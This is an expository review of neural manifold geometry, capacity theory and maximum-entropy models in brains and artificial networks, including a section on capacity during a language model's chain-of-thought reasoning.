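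Lowering D_a from 36 to 9 would raise the 6.7% in the first cell to 22.7%. This is because in many dimensions, the distances from a new response to the training examples are all close to their typical value, so chance matters less. But high dimension also lowers manifold capacity. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) point out in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that low-dimensional manifolds help a population separate many familiar objects, while high-dimensional ones help it learn new objects quickly.

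### How well the formula predicted errors

Sorscher and colleagues took a ResNet50 image network trained on 1,000 categories and tested prototype learning on 1,000 categories it had never seen. For pairs of new categories, the readout was right 92.0% of the time after one example of each and 98.6% after five of each. On raw pixels or an untrained network, accuracy was around 50 to 65%.

They then measured the geometry of each pair and compared the predicted error with the simulated one. The points lie close to the theoretical curve, although the agreement is shown in plots without a single measure of fit. The formula also accounts for unequal error rates within a pair. After one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the readout recognised 87% of new prairie gentians but only 44% of new plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

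The same test used recordings from macaque monkeys that had viewed 64 computer-generated objects against natural backgrounds. Five-shot accuracy was 69% from 88 recording sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, and 84% from 168 sites in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a later one. The formula again predicted which pairs would be hard. Recording from only M neurons reduces the SNR by a factor of √(1 + D/M), but D was about 12 in IT, so using 168 sites reduced it by only about 3%.

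These errors come from a simulated readout applied to recorded activity. They show what a downstream neuron could learn from IT, but not whether monkeys learn new objects this way. Sorscher and colleagues propose testing whether people show the predicted pattern of errors.

Areas and layers with similar accuracy also differed in geometry. Manifold dimension was lowest in V4 but highest in the network layer that best matched V4. Greater separation between the centres compensated for the low dimension in V4. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found something similar in brain scans of eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs. The SNR predicted five-shot errors well, but across the higher visual areas it barely changed, while distance and dimension changed in opposite directions. They did not find the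 rise in dimension from V4 to later areas that Sorscher and colleagues reported in monkeys. This may reflect the species or the method, since each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons.

### Why models with equal scores can differ

Researchers often judge a network as a model of visual cortex by how well a regression from its activations predicts the responses of real neurons to new images. Many quite different networks get similar scores. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) used results from statistical physics to split the regression's prediction error into parts.

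The calculation starts with a table of inner products between the network's responses to every pair of images. An eigenvector of this table is a pattern across the images, for instance high for animals and low for vehicles, and its eigenvalue λ_i measures how strongly the network's activity follows that pattern. The next quantity, W_i, is the share of the recorded neurons' activity that follows the same pattern. After training on p images, the expected error is

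E = sum over i of W_i × κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλ_i + κ)²].

Here κ and γ depend on the eigenvalues, p and the regression's penalty for large weights, but not on the neurons. The regression learns patterns with large eigenvalues faster than the rest. A network therefore predicts neurons well if the patterns that dominate its own activity also account for much of the neurons' activity.

Suppose a network has two patterns, with pλ equal to 9κ for the strong one and κ/9 for the weak one. Apart from the common factor 1/(1 − γ), the remaining errors are 1% and 81% of each pattern's W, respectively. The total is 0.09 if 90% of the neural activity follows the strong pattern and 0.73 if 90% follows the weak one. The network's eigenvalues are identical in both cases, so only the patterns' alignment with the neurons explains the eightfold difference.

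Canatar and colleagues summarise the individual errors by a radius, the square root of the sum of their squares, and a dimension, which counts how many patterns share the error. The total error equals the radius times the square root of the dimension. A total error of 0.3 could come from one pattern (radius 0.3, dimension 1) or from nine patterns with equal errors (radius 0.1, dimension 9).

They applied this to 516 layers from 32 networks and to recordings from four visual areas. Predicted and actual errors agreed closely, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for the earlier areas V1 and V2, where only 135 images were available. Layers with similar errors often differed in radius and dimension. For example, a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool it) predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as an ordinary one, but its errors fell in fewer patterns.

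Canatar and colleagues also used the theory to ask why training helps. They combined the eigenvalues of a trained ResNet50 with the alignment of an untrained one, and vice versa. For IT, the trained network's alignment gave a low error with either set of eigenvalues. Measuring the network's dimension from its eigenvalues alone would have missed this, and in these data that dimension correlated poorly with the error. Canatar and colleagues had expected the networks to span a wider range of radius and dimension, and they don't know whether the limit comes from the architectures or the mathematics.

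### The same output from a different hidden layer

Two networks with the same score can have different representational geometry. Two linear networks can have very different geometry even if they produce the same output for every possible input.

In a two-layer linear network, the first layer turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the second turns h into an output y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to Qh but leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. The distances between hidden responses stay the same if Q is a rotation, but most other choices of Q change them.

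Suppose a network has two hidden units that each copy one input, and an output that adds their responses. Three stimuli produce the hidden responses A = (1, 1), B = (5, 2) and C = (2, 3), so the outputs are 2, 7 and 5. If we multiply the second unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the hidden responses become (1, 10), (5, 20) and (2, 30), but the outputs don't change.

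| | Original | Rescaled | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance A–B | 4.1 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Distance A–C | 2.2 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Distance B–C | 3.2 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 102 | 2.8 |

After the rescaling, A's nearest neighbour is B instead of C. A prototype readout with B and C as its two examples would therefore change its answer for A, even though the network's own output has not changed. A linear probe with enough data would perform just as well as before, because its weights can absorb Q⁻¹. The rescaling therefore affects some measures of potential use but not others.

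### Which constraints tie the two together

The last column of the table shows the network that computes the same function with the smallest possible weights. All its hidden responses lie on one line, and the distance between any two is 0.84 times the difference between their outputs. Here the function does determine the distances. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) establishes when this happens for two-layer linear networks. It derives formulas for every set of weights that minimises the training error, for any data and regardless of how the network reached those weights, provided the hidden layer is wide enough.

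A network that only has to fit its training data can have almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that learned where 16 items belong in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solved the task while the hidden responses, plotted together, formed the shape of an elephant. The similarities between those responses contained no information about the hierarchy.

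They then tested which further requirements would remove this freedom. Two plausible candidates, accuracy on new data and robustness to input noise, do not. Accuracy on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, and Q cancels out of that product. Robustness to input noise also depends only on the product, so it favours a smaller overall map but doesn't constrain how that map is split between the two layers.

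When the weights are noisy, an error in the readout weights W₂ raises the loss more if the hidden activity they multiply is large, and an error in the input weights W₁ raises it more if W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with the sum of the squared hidden activity and the squared readout weights. Minimising this sum fixes the hidden responses up to rotation and reflection, and so fixes every distance between them. Minimising the sum of all squared weights also fixes these distances, but the two minimisations can give different distances unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two networks with the same function may therefore have only partly similar representations, even when the geometry of each is fully determined.

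This affects common ways of comparing networks. Braun and colleagues let the weights vary randomly among equally good solutions. The accuracy of predicting one hidden layer from another by regression depended mainly on the type of solution, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. A readout trained on the initial hidden layer soon failed, which suggests the slow drift seen in some brain recordings need not mean the function has changed.

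Real networks are nonlinear, so an arbitrary Q no longer cancels. In networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative input, one can still rescale a unit, duplicate it or add units whose output is not used. Braun and colleagues applied these changes to networks that classify handwritten digits. The output stayed exactly the same, but noise in the weights degraded the altered networks faster than the originals. The researchers also rearranged one network's responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image.

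Their analysis shows which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) address that question for deep linear networks in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. Training in small random batches acts approximately like adding a penalty on large gradients. They proved that the solutions with the smallest penalty all share one representation, up to rotation and overall scale, even across networks of different widths and depths. The result is fragile. They list at least six ways to break it, and it fails if the size of the prediction errors depends on the input.

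### Reasoning from geometry to function and back

The few-shot formula predicts function from geometry. It applies to both a monkey's cortex and an image network, regardless of how the geometry arose, as long as a later stage reads the population by comparing prototypes.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that two representations carrying exactly the same information about the input are equally useful for every task that the input determines, given readouts able to extract that information. The converse is false, because two representations can serve one task equally well while discarding different details irrelevant to it. Whether two representations carry the same information also depends on the readout, since they may differ under a limited readout but be equivalent under a more flexible one.

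Inferring geometry from function requires an assumption about why the system reached one solution among many. The reason could be small weights, noisy connections or the bias of a training method, and each needs its own evidence. Noise is a plausible explanation for brains because synapses are noisy, but the proof that noise determines representational distances covers only linear networks.

Matching behaviour more closely cannot replace such an assumption. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of models that includes classifiers and language models. If two of these models assign identical probabilities to every output, and their representations span the whole available space, their final representations can differ only by an invertible linear map, which is the same freedom as Q. If the probabilities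 are merely very close, by the standard measure of difference between distributions, this guarantee no longer holds. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models with an arbitrarily small difference in output whose representations no linear map could match. They also found substantially different representations among image classifiers of similar accuracy.

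## Capacity measured in trained networks and recorded brains

Most image-recognition networks end in a linear readout. If capacity theory describes them well, training should make their object manifolds smaller and lower-dimensional by the final layers. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, and later studies of networks and brains have built on their measurements.

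### Object manifolds in image networks

Cohen and colleagues studied AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They picked 50 categories, ran their images through both networks, and sampled 4,096 units at every layer. Some analyses used all roughly 1,000 images in each category, and others used only the tenth that AlexNet classified most confidently.

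If each category is a random set of M images, the readout has to classify M unrelated points per category. It can separate two points per neuron, so the capacity is 2/M, or 0.02 for 100 images. The real categories had no more capacity than this on raw pixels. In the last layers, their capacity was about ten times the random level, and most of the increase came late in the network. VGG-16, which classifies ImageNet more accurately than AlexNet, also reached a higher capacity.

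Networks with the same architecture but random weights showed very little of this increase in capacity, so it comes mostly from training. When the researchers shuffled the images between categories, capacity in the trained network stayed flat from layer to layer, so the increase is specific to the real categories.

In AlexNet, the manifold dimension started above 80 in the early layers, rose somewhat, and then fell to about 20 in the last layer. The radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The starting values are close to those of random points, for which the theory gives a radius of 1.46 and, with 100 images, a dimension of 73. With the rounded values, the short formula α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D shows roughly how much each change adds to capacity.

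| | Radius 1.4 | Radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 80 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| Dimension 20 | 0.076 | 0.128 |

The fall in dimension alone multiplies capacity by 4, the fall in radius alone by 1.7, and the two together by 6.8. This calculation is only illustrative, because it uses averages over categories and leaves out the correlations between their centres. But it agrees with a comparison by Cohen and colleagues, who replaced the manifolds with balls that had the measured dimension but kept the radius from the pixel layer. In the last layers, these balls had 55% of the full capacity, compared with 59% in the table (0.076 out of 0.128).

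Correlations between centres also fell through the trained network, which helps a readout, but stayed high in the untrained one. No single operation produced all these improvements. Setting negative activations to zero reduced the radius and correlations but raised the dimension. Pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, reduced the radius and dimension but usually raised the correlations. Only sequences of operations with trained weights gave a consistent net gain.

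Cohen and colleagues then altered the manifolds directly. Capacity fell when they enlarged each manifold around its centre and rose when they randomised the positions of the centres. This confirms that geometry determines capacity, as the theory requires. They did not feed the altered responses into the rest of the network, so the experiment doesn't show that the network's answers depend on capacity.

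Chou, Le and colleagues tracked the same quantities during training in their 2025 paper on feature learning, which is also the source of the short formula. Theorists often divide learning into two regimes. In the lazy regime, the hidden features stay close to their random starting values, and nearly all of the learning happens in the readout. In the rich regime, the hidden features change to suit the task. Chou, Le and colleagues found that capacity rises as networks learn features, and that the accompanying changes in geometry reveal stages and strategies of learning that this division misses. Because capacity depends on both radius and dimension, two networks can gain the same amount of capacity through different changes in radius and dimension.

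### Vision, learning and movement in recorded brains

Chou, Kim and colleagues turned their version of capacity, in which the experimenter chooses the labels, into GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), a method for analyzing neural recordings. They applied GLUE to more than seven datasets from mice, monkeys and people. The group's web page lists the work as a preprint under review, and a September 2026 paper also cites it as a preprint.

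In one dataset, two macaques viewed objects from eight categories, such as boats, faces and fruits, with at least 350 images per category. Electrodes recorded from 126 sites in V4 and 189 in IT. The capacity for telling one category from the other seven rose from the pixels to V4 and again from V4 to IT. It did not rise for shuffled categories. The radius and dimension of the categories fell at both steps. From V4 to IT, the centres of the categories also moved apart, which helps a readout, but their axes became less aligned, which hurts it.

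The dimension measured with GLUE falls from V4 to IT, whereas Sorscher and colleagues found a lower dimension in V4 than in IT for monkeys that viewed similar images. Both results can be right, because Sorscher and colleagues measured the ordinary variance of responses to each of 64 single objects, while GLUE measures the spread of anchor points across whole categories.

In the second dataset, four mice learned to report whether a series of events was faster or slower than 16 per second by licking one of two spouts. The researchers had imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, and Chou, Kim and colleagues used the activity from the last tenth of a second before each choice to build one manifold for fast trials and one for slow trials. Across 22 sessions of an example mouse, capacity had a correlation of 0.76 with the mouse's accuracy. The share of individual neurons that predicted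 the choice correlated less strongly with accuracy (0.47).

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the control with shuffled labels also correlated with accuracy (magnitude 0.51, p = 0.014). Chou, Kim and colleagues call this correlation non-significant, although the p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and they give it as positive in the text but negative in a figure caption. If it is positive, part of the rise in capacity was unrelated to the two categories. Second, a more accurate mouse licks the same spout on nearly every fast trial. Neurons that encoded only the coming lick would therefore separate fast from slow trials increasingly well as the mouse learned, unless the analysis corrected for the choice.

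The third dataset shows changes within a single movement. Four monkeys reached for one of eight targets arranged in a circle while electrode arrays recorded more than 90 neurons in each of two motor areas per session. In an example monkey with 62 sessions, the capacity for separating the targets rose sharply when the target appeared and again after the signal to move. With shuffled targets, capacity did not change. The centres of the eight manifolds also came to form a ring, like the targets.

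GLUE predicts how many neurons a readout would need to separate the categories. In the mouse data, these predictions matched simulated readouts almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). This is good evidence for the mathematics, but no one knows whether a real downstream neuron reads the population in this way. Chou, Kim and colleagues write that establishing a causal link to behaviour will require experiments that perturb the activity.

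### Differences between individuals and between cell types

*Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* compares capacity with behaviour across individual animals. Young zebrafish learned that food followed one amino-acid odour but not another. The researchers then detached each fish's head, kept the tissue alive, and exposed part of the brain with its connection to the nose intact. They imaged pDp, the fish counterpart of the mammalian olfactory cortex, while applying three amino acids and three bile acids to the nose. They calculated capacity for each pair of odours from 700 neurons.

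Capacity was higher in the 25 trained fish than in six untrained ones, by 9.6% for pairs of amino acids, 8.6% for mixed pairs and 5.6% for pairs of bile acids. In each case the spread was larger than the average gain. Training did not involve bile acids, so part of the effect was not specific to the learned odours. The comparison can't separate learning from exposure, because the untrained fish had not experienced the training odours.

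Among the trained fish, those with higher capacity distinguished the rewarded odour from the unrewarded one more strongly in their behaviour (correlation 0.56). The accuracy of a standard linear decoder also correlated positively with behaviour, but not significantly. With only 25 fish, this difference doesn't establish that capacity is the better predictor. Training also increased capacity in adult fish, but the researchers base their claim about behaviour on the juveniles.

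In *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy*, Suarez Omedas and Williamson (2026) used capacity to compare types of neuron. They played tones to mice with and without continuous background noise and imaged three populations in the auditory cortex: 961 neurons in the upper layers, 2,576 deep neurons that project within the forebrain, and 566 deep neurons that project to lower structures such as the midbrain. Each of the eight tone frequencies defined one manifold.

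Background noise made the manifolds harder to separate in the upper layers and in the deep neurons that project to lower structures. It had no significant effect on capacity, radius or dimension in the deep neurons that project within the forebrain. Noise may still affect these neurons, because it increased the radius when the researchers defined a separate manifold for each of the 48 combinations of frequency and loudness. Capacity and dimension again showed no significant change.

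A population measure can detect changes that average tuning curves miss. In the neurons that project to lower structures, these curves (the neurons' mean responses to each frequency and loudness) barely changed in noise, yet capacity fell. Decoders trained to detect the tones or identify their frequency also did worse on this population. Suarez Omedas and Williamson did not test the mice's hearing, so their results describe the information available in each population, not what the animals perceive.

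### A language model working through a problem

An image network processes a picture in one pass through its layers, but a language model using chain of thought writes out its reasoning one token at a time and can use its earlier text. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) measured how capacity changes during this reasoning.

The main task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. There were 256 expressions, each with 31 operations, or nodes, arranged in a tree. The model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, released with open weights by the French company Mistral. It got 99.2% of the final answers right when it could write out its reasoning, and 59% when it had to answer immediately, where guessing would give 50%.

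The instructions made the model solve the nodes in a fixed order and write a header, a "Logic" line and a "Result" line for each, so the researchers could compare all 256 runs at the same point. One such point was just after the model had written "Result:" for node 11 but before it wrote the answer. They split the 256 population responses at that point by whether node 11 was true or false. Capacity is 2 divided by the critical dimension, the number of random dimensions needed to separate the two groups. For 256 unstructured points, the critical dimension would be about 128 and the capacity about 0.016.

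In layer 20, a node's capacity began to rise as the model wrote out the node's inputs. It peaked just before the model wrote the result, then fell back to near the random level. A second, smaller peak came when the model used the result to work out the parent node. Linear probes, however, could still recover the node's value with over 90% accuracy while the model was working on the next two nodes. The rise in capacity began in layers 13 to 15 and spread to the other layers. The later fall was steepest in the middle layers.

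Chun and colleagues repeated the measurement on a task in ordinary language. The model read a paragraph about an applicant, compared details such as age and income with thresholds, and combined four such criteria to decide whether the applicant was eligible. In one version it used a fixed format, and in another it reasoned in free text with only a short label at the start of each step. They also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

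| Model and task | Final answer right | Every step right |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B, logic | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, logic | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, logic | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B, eligibility, fixed format | 100% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 8B, eligibility, free text | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, eligibility, free text | 64.8% | 43.4% |

The same rise and fall appeared in every row, so it doesn't depend on one model or on the rigid format. It also doesn't guarantee success, since it appeared in a model that completed fewer than half of the problems without a mistake.

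The second peak in the child nodes' capacity is unlikely to arise only because the model is about to write their values. When the model works out a parent node, it normally copies the values of the two child nodes into the "Logic" line, so the researchers told it to write fifteen asterisks in place of that line. In the eligibility task, they masked the lines that combine the criteria. The child nodes' capacity still rose at the parent step.

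### Retention and readiness

Chun and colleagues interpret the gap between the two measures as a difference between "retention" and "readiness". On their reading, high probe accuracy shows that the model still holds the information, while high capacity shows that the information is in a form the next computation can use. They propose that the model moves finished results out of the directions it uses for computation, so that old values don't interfere with new ones.

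The timing of the peaks and the masked runs both fit this account. Chun and colleagues also found that the directions that best separate a node's two values differ between when the model solves the node and when it recalls it. A node's capacity correlated strongly with how much the model attended to earlier tokens. But this evidence all comes from measuring activity, and none of it shows that a later layer fails to use information when its capacity is low.

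A made-up example shows that capacity can fall without any loss to a readout. Two classes lie at +1 and −1 along one axis, and each also fills a ball along ten other axes unrelated to the class. If the radius of the balls grows from 0.5 to 3, the critical dimension rises from about 3 to about 9, and the capacity falls from about 0.7 to about 0.2. Yet a readout that uses only the first axis classifies every point correctly at both radii. In the logic task, the model's work on the next node could add this sort of irrelevant variation. The capacity for the first node's value would then fall even if the model left the encoding of that value unchanged.

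Whether such a fall in capacity matters depends on how the later layers read the activity. Capacity describes how well a readout could do with a random selection of dimensions, but the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights, which training may have tuned to the one axis that matters. Those layers could then readily use a value even if its capacity is low.

The two measures also treat mistakes differently. Capacity allows no errors, so a few stray responses can greatly increase the number of dimensions needed, while a probe with 90% accuracy can get about 25 of the 256 wrong. Some of the gap may therefore come from a few stray responses, with no change in how the model stores the rest.

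Researchers could test the idea of readiness more directly by changing a node's stored value after its capacity had fallen and seeing whether the model's later answers changed. They would also have to prevent the model from rereading the result in its own text.

Chun and colleagues also argue that the peaks support the view that written reasoning reflects real computation rather than just a justification added afterwards. Accuracy falls from 99.2% to 59% when the model can't write out its steps, which is more direct evidence because it comes from changing what the model does. They tested only small and medium-sized models on problems with a fixed tree of steps, and leave larger models and open-ended problems, such as competition mathematics, for future work.

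### How the experimenter's choices affect capacity

Measured capacity depends on the number of trials as well as on the brain or network. The random level is 2/M for M responses per class, which is 0.02 for 100 responses and 0.002 for 1,000, so raw capacities from experiments with different numbers of trials are not comparable. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this by dividing capacity by the random level. In *Sensory cortex plasticity supports auditory social learning*, Paraouty, Yao and colleagues (2023) randomly drew equal numbers of trials for two sounds, calculated the capacity, and averaged it over 30 draws. They also excluded three animals that had fewer than five usable neurons in every session.

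The number of neurons matters most in small recordings. Cohen and colleagues found that radius and dimension hardly depended on the number of units once there were several hundred, and capacity in the zebrafish was almost independent of the number of neurons sampled. Many recordings have fewer neurons than that. Suarez Omedas and Williamson used random sets of 40, so no manifold could have a dimension above 40. Such results can support comparisons between conditions with equal numbers of neurons, but their absolute values mean little.

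The experimenter also decides which responses belong to the same manifold, and this can change the conclusion. In the mouse auditory cortex, noise affected the manifold radius in one group of neurons when each manifold contained responses to one frequency at one loudness, but not when it pooled all loudness levels. A low capacity may only mean that the neurons separate the same responses well into classes other than the ones the experimenter chose.

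Capacity also measures only what a linear readout can do. Suarez Omedas and Williamson partly addressed this by training small nonlinear networks to detect the tones and tell their frequencies apart. Noise impaired these decoders in the same two populations where it lowered capacity, so in this case the conclusion did not depend on a linear readout. Chun and colleagues made no such comparison and acknowledge that language models may also rely on nonlinear computations that capacity does not fully capture.

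## Boltzmann models of neural activity and of network weights

Manifold capacity depends on how the experimenter sorts responses into classes. Another approach from statistical physics needs no classes. It gives a probability to every state a system could be in, using the Boltzmann distribution:

P(state) = exp(−E(state)/T) / Z.

Here E is the energy of the state, T is the temperature, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1, each extra unit of energy makes a state about 2.7 times less likely, and at higher temperatures this factor is smaller.

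In a gas, E is a physical energy. Neuroscientists use the same formula for patterns of spikes, where E only measures how rare a pattern is. Machine-learning researchers use it for the weights of a trained network, where E is proportional to the network's error on its data.

### The least structured model of spikes

A recording can be divided into 20-millisecond windows, with σ_i equal to 1 if neuron i fires in a window and 0 if it doesn't. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, so no experiment can measure how often each one occurs. An experimenter can measure how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together.

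Infinitely many distributions match those measurements. The maximum-entropy method picks the most random of them, so that the model contains no structure the measurements don't require. To find it, we maximise the entropy, −Σ P ln P, while holding the measured averages fixed. Each fixed average gets a multiplier, b_i for the rate of neuron i and J_ij for the pair i and j. Setting the derivative with respect to each P to zero makes ln P a weighted sum of the measured quantities:

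P(σ) = (1/Z) exp(Σ b_i σ_i + Σ J_ij σ_i σ_j), with the second sum over pairs.

This is a Boltzmann distribution at T = 1, and physicists know it as the Ising model of a magnet. A negative b_i makes neuron i mostly silent, and a positive J_ij makes neurons i and j fire together more often. If we fix only the firing rates, every J_ij is zero and the neurons are independent.

If two neurons each fire in 10% of windows and fire together in 2%, the fit gives b = −2.33 for each neuron and J = 0.94.

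| Pattern | Energy | Probability | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 0 | 82% | 81% |
| Only the first | 2.33 | 8% | 9% |
| Only the second | 2.33 | 8% | 9% |
| Both fire | 3.71 | 2% | 1% |

The correlation lowers the entropy by less than 1%, from 0.938 to 0.931 bits. The model is also certain to fit here, because two rates and one pairwise correlation determine all four probabilities.

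Testing the pairwise model takes at least three neurons. If all three have these rates and pairwise frequencies, they could fire together in anywhere from 0 to 2% of windows. The model predicts 0.64%, while independent neurons at the same rates would give 0.1%. The model has no parameters left to adjust, so a recording can show whether its prediction is right.

### Tests in the retina and the hippocampus

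Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, recorded 40 output cells of a salamander's retina while it responded to films of natural scenes. About 90% of the pairwise correlations fell between −0.02 and 0.1, so any two cells were nearly independent. But the population as a whole was not nearly independent, since ten cells fired together several times a minute, and independent cells would have done so only once every three weeks.

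They then fitted the pairwise model to groups of ten cells. The model has 55 parameters and captured about 90% of the total correlation, measured as the drop in entropy from the independent model to the data. Telling the model's patterns from the real ones typically took thousands of samples. Another model, in which each cell responds independently to the film, did worse in 232 of 250 groups despite having about 10,000 parameters. The pairwise model did similarly well on guinea pig retina and on cortical neurons grown in a dish.

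Meshulam and Bialek (2024), in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, review tests of whether the pairwise model's success with ten cells extends to larger groups, including several tests of their own. With 40 or more retinal cells, the model gets the number of simultaneously active cells slightly wrong. Researchers corrected this by also making the model match the measured probability of each possible number of active cells. For 120 cells, the improved model predicted each cell's activity from the other cells alone, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.8 with the cell's actual firing rate during a repeated film.

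That result suggests that a later stage could infer spikes it missed from those it received, as a reader can fill in a missing letter. This is a potential use, as the recordings don't show that the brain corrects errors this way.

The most demanding test used the mouse hippocampus. The researchers built 150 groups of 100 cells from three mice, with nearly the same distribution of pairwise correlations in each group. Some groups came from a circle of radius 0.07 mm and others from areas up to 0.22 mm in radius. In the densest groups, the model predicted most of the roughly 160,000 three-way correlations to within measurement error. In the sparsest groups, it failed to predict these correlations or even how many cells were active at once. So the method doesn't succeed automatically, and its success provides information about the local network that pairwise correlations alone don't.

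The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. On some runs along a track, several place cells stayed silent when the mouse reached the spots where they usually fire. A model based only on the mouse's position could not predict this, but the pairwise model predicted it from the activity of the other cells.

Pairwise models scale poorly to larger populations because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of neurons, from 5,050 for 100 neurons to about 500,000 for 1,000. One alternative drops the pairwise correlations and fixes how often each of many readouts with random weights would exceed its threshold. Meshulam and Bialek report that this approach matched the best earlier models for 178 neurons in a macaque's visual cortex, and that replacing the least useful readouts gave the same performance with a tenth of the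 parameters.

### A good fit is not a wiring diagram

J_ij is not a reliable measure of the strength of a connection between two neurons, because it is symmetric by construction and synapses often run one way. Two neurons with no connection can also get a positive J_ij if an unrecorded third neuron drives both.

Meshulam and Bialek show that any pairwise model can be rewritten exactly as one in which the neurons don't interact and each responds to fluctuating hidden inputs. Both versions give every pattern the same probability, so counting patterns can't distinguish them. The basic model also describes only activity at single moments, and many different dynamics could produce the same pattern frequencies.

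### The claim that brains sit near a critical point

A magnet loses its magnetisation when heated past a particular temperature, called its critical point. Near this point, small influences have large effects and fluctuations occur at every size. Some physicists have proposed that networks of neurons also operate near a critical point.

*Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) connects this idea to Zipf's law, which was first noticed in language. Under this law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word is half as frequent as the first. If spike patterns follow the law, patterns that are ten times rarer are also ten times more numerous, so common and rare patterns both make up a substantial share of the activity.

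Normally, almost all the states that occur in a large system have nearly the same log probability per unit. The specific heat measures the spread in log probability. It is the variance of the log probability divided by the number of neurons, and at a critical point it grows without limit as the system gets larger.

Meshulam and Bialek describe several pieces of evidence:

- In models fitted to up to 120 retinal cells, researchers varied the strength of the interactions while keeping each cell's firing rate fixed. The specific heat peaked within about 10% of the real strength. The peak was higher and closer to the real value in larger groups.
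- In the hippocampus, researchers repeatedly merged the most correlated neurons into clusters. The variance of a cluster's activity grew as the number of neurons to the power 1.4, compared with 1 for independent neurons and 2 for perfectly correlated ones. Similar power laws appeared in many areas of the mouse brain and in species from worms to monkeys.
- Bursts of activity, called avalanches, have sizes that follow a power law. In one recording of 208 neurons in a mouse's motor cortex, researchers found this scaling over a thousandfold range.

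The proposed benefits are sensitivity to weak inputs, coordination over long distances and access to many time scales. Learning from errors that appear late may also be easiest near the boundary between stable and chaotic dynamics. The error signal has to pass back through the network's earlier activity, and it dies away if the dynamics are very stable and explodes if they are chaotic. The circuit that holds the eyes in position is an example, because it must store a position for much longer than a single neuron's activity lasts.

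These arguments are about what a critical network could do, and a peak in the specific heat doesn't show that an animal gains any of these advantages.

### Hidden inputs and partial samples

Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013) showed in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* that a hidden shared input can produce the same signatures without interactions or finely tuned parameters.

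For example, suppose 100 neurons fire independently with the same probability p, but p varies from moment to moment and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Averaging over p makes every total from 0 to 100 active neurons equally likely, with probability 1/101. There are 100 patterns with one active neuron, so each has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. There are about 10²⁹ patterns with 50 active neurons, so each has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. At every level of activity, a pattern's probability is inversely proportional to the number of patterns at that level, which is Zipf's law up to a small correction. The variation in p could come from changes in the brightness of a scene or the animal's alertness.

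A separate objection is that signatures of criticality can result from how cells are sampled. Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues (2016), in *Signatures of criticality arise in simple neural population models with correlations*, found these signatures in simple feed-forward models of the retina. They appeared whenever the data had correlations and the analysis drew random subsets of the cells.

In an ordinary magnet in which every unit interacts with every other, the average correlation shrinks as the system grows. But if we draw n cells at random from one fixed recording, the average correlation c is the same for every n. If the cells are similar, the variance of their summed activity, divided by n, is then proportional to 1 + (n − 1)c. With c = 0.05, this factor rises from 1.45 for ten cells to 5.95 for a hundred, and the specific heat tends to rise with it. A specific heat peak that grows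 with group size is therefore weak evidence for criticality.

Partial recording can also distort measurements of a system that really is critical. An avalanche may spread through the whole network while the electrodes detect only part of it. *Subsampling scaling* (2017) simulated partial recording of critical networks and recovered much of the true distribution of avalanche sizes by rescaling for the fraction of units sampled.

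Morrell and colleagues (2021) extended the hidden-input argument to the power laws that come from merging neurons. Meshulam and Bialek reply that such a model gives only approximate power laws and leaves unclear why the exponents agree between animals. In their experiments, one exponent agreed to within about 0.015 across three mice.

They also test the obvious candidates for the hidden input. In the hippocampus, a model driven only by the mouse's position underestimates the three-way correlations and doesn't produce the critical signatures. In the retina, showing the same film repeatedly fixes the visual input at each moment of the film, so any correlations it causes should vanish. But many pairs of cells remained correlated, some more strongly than before.

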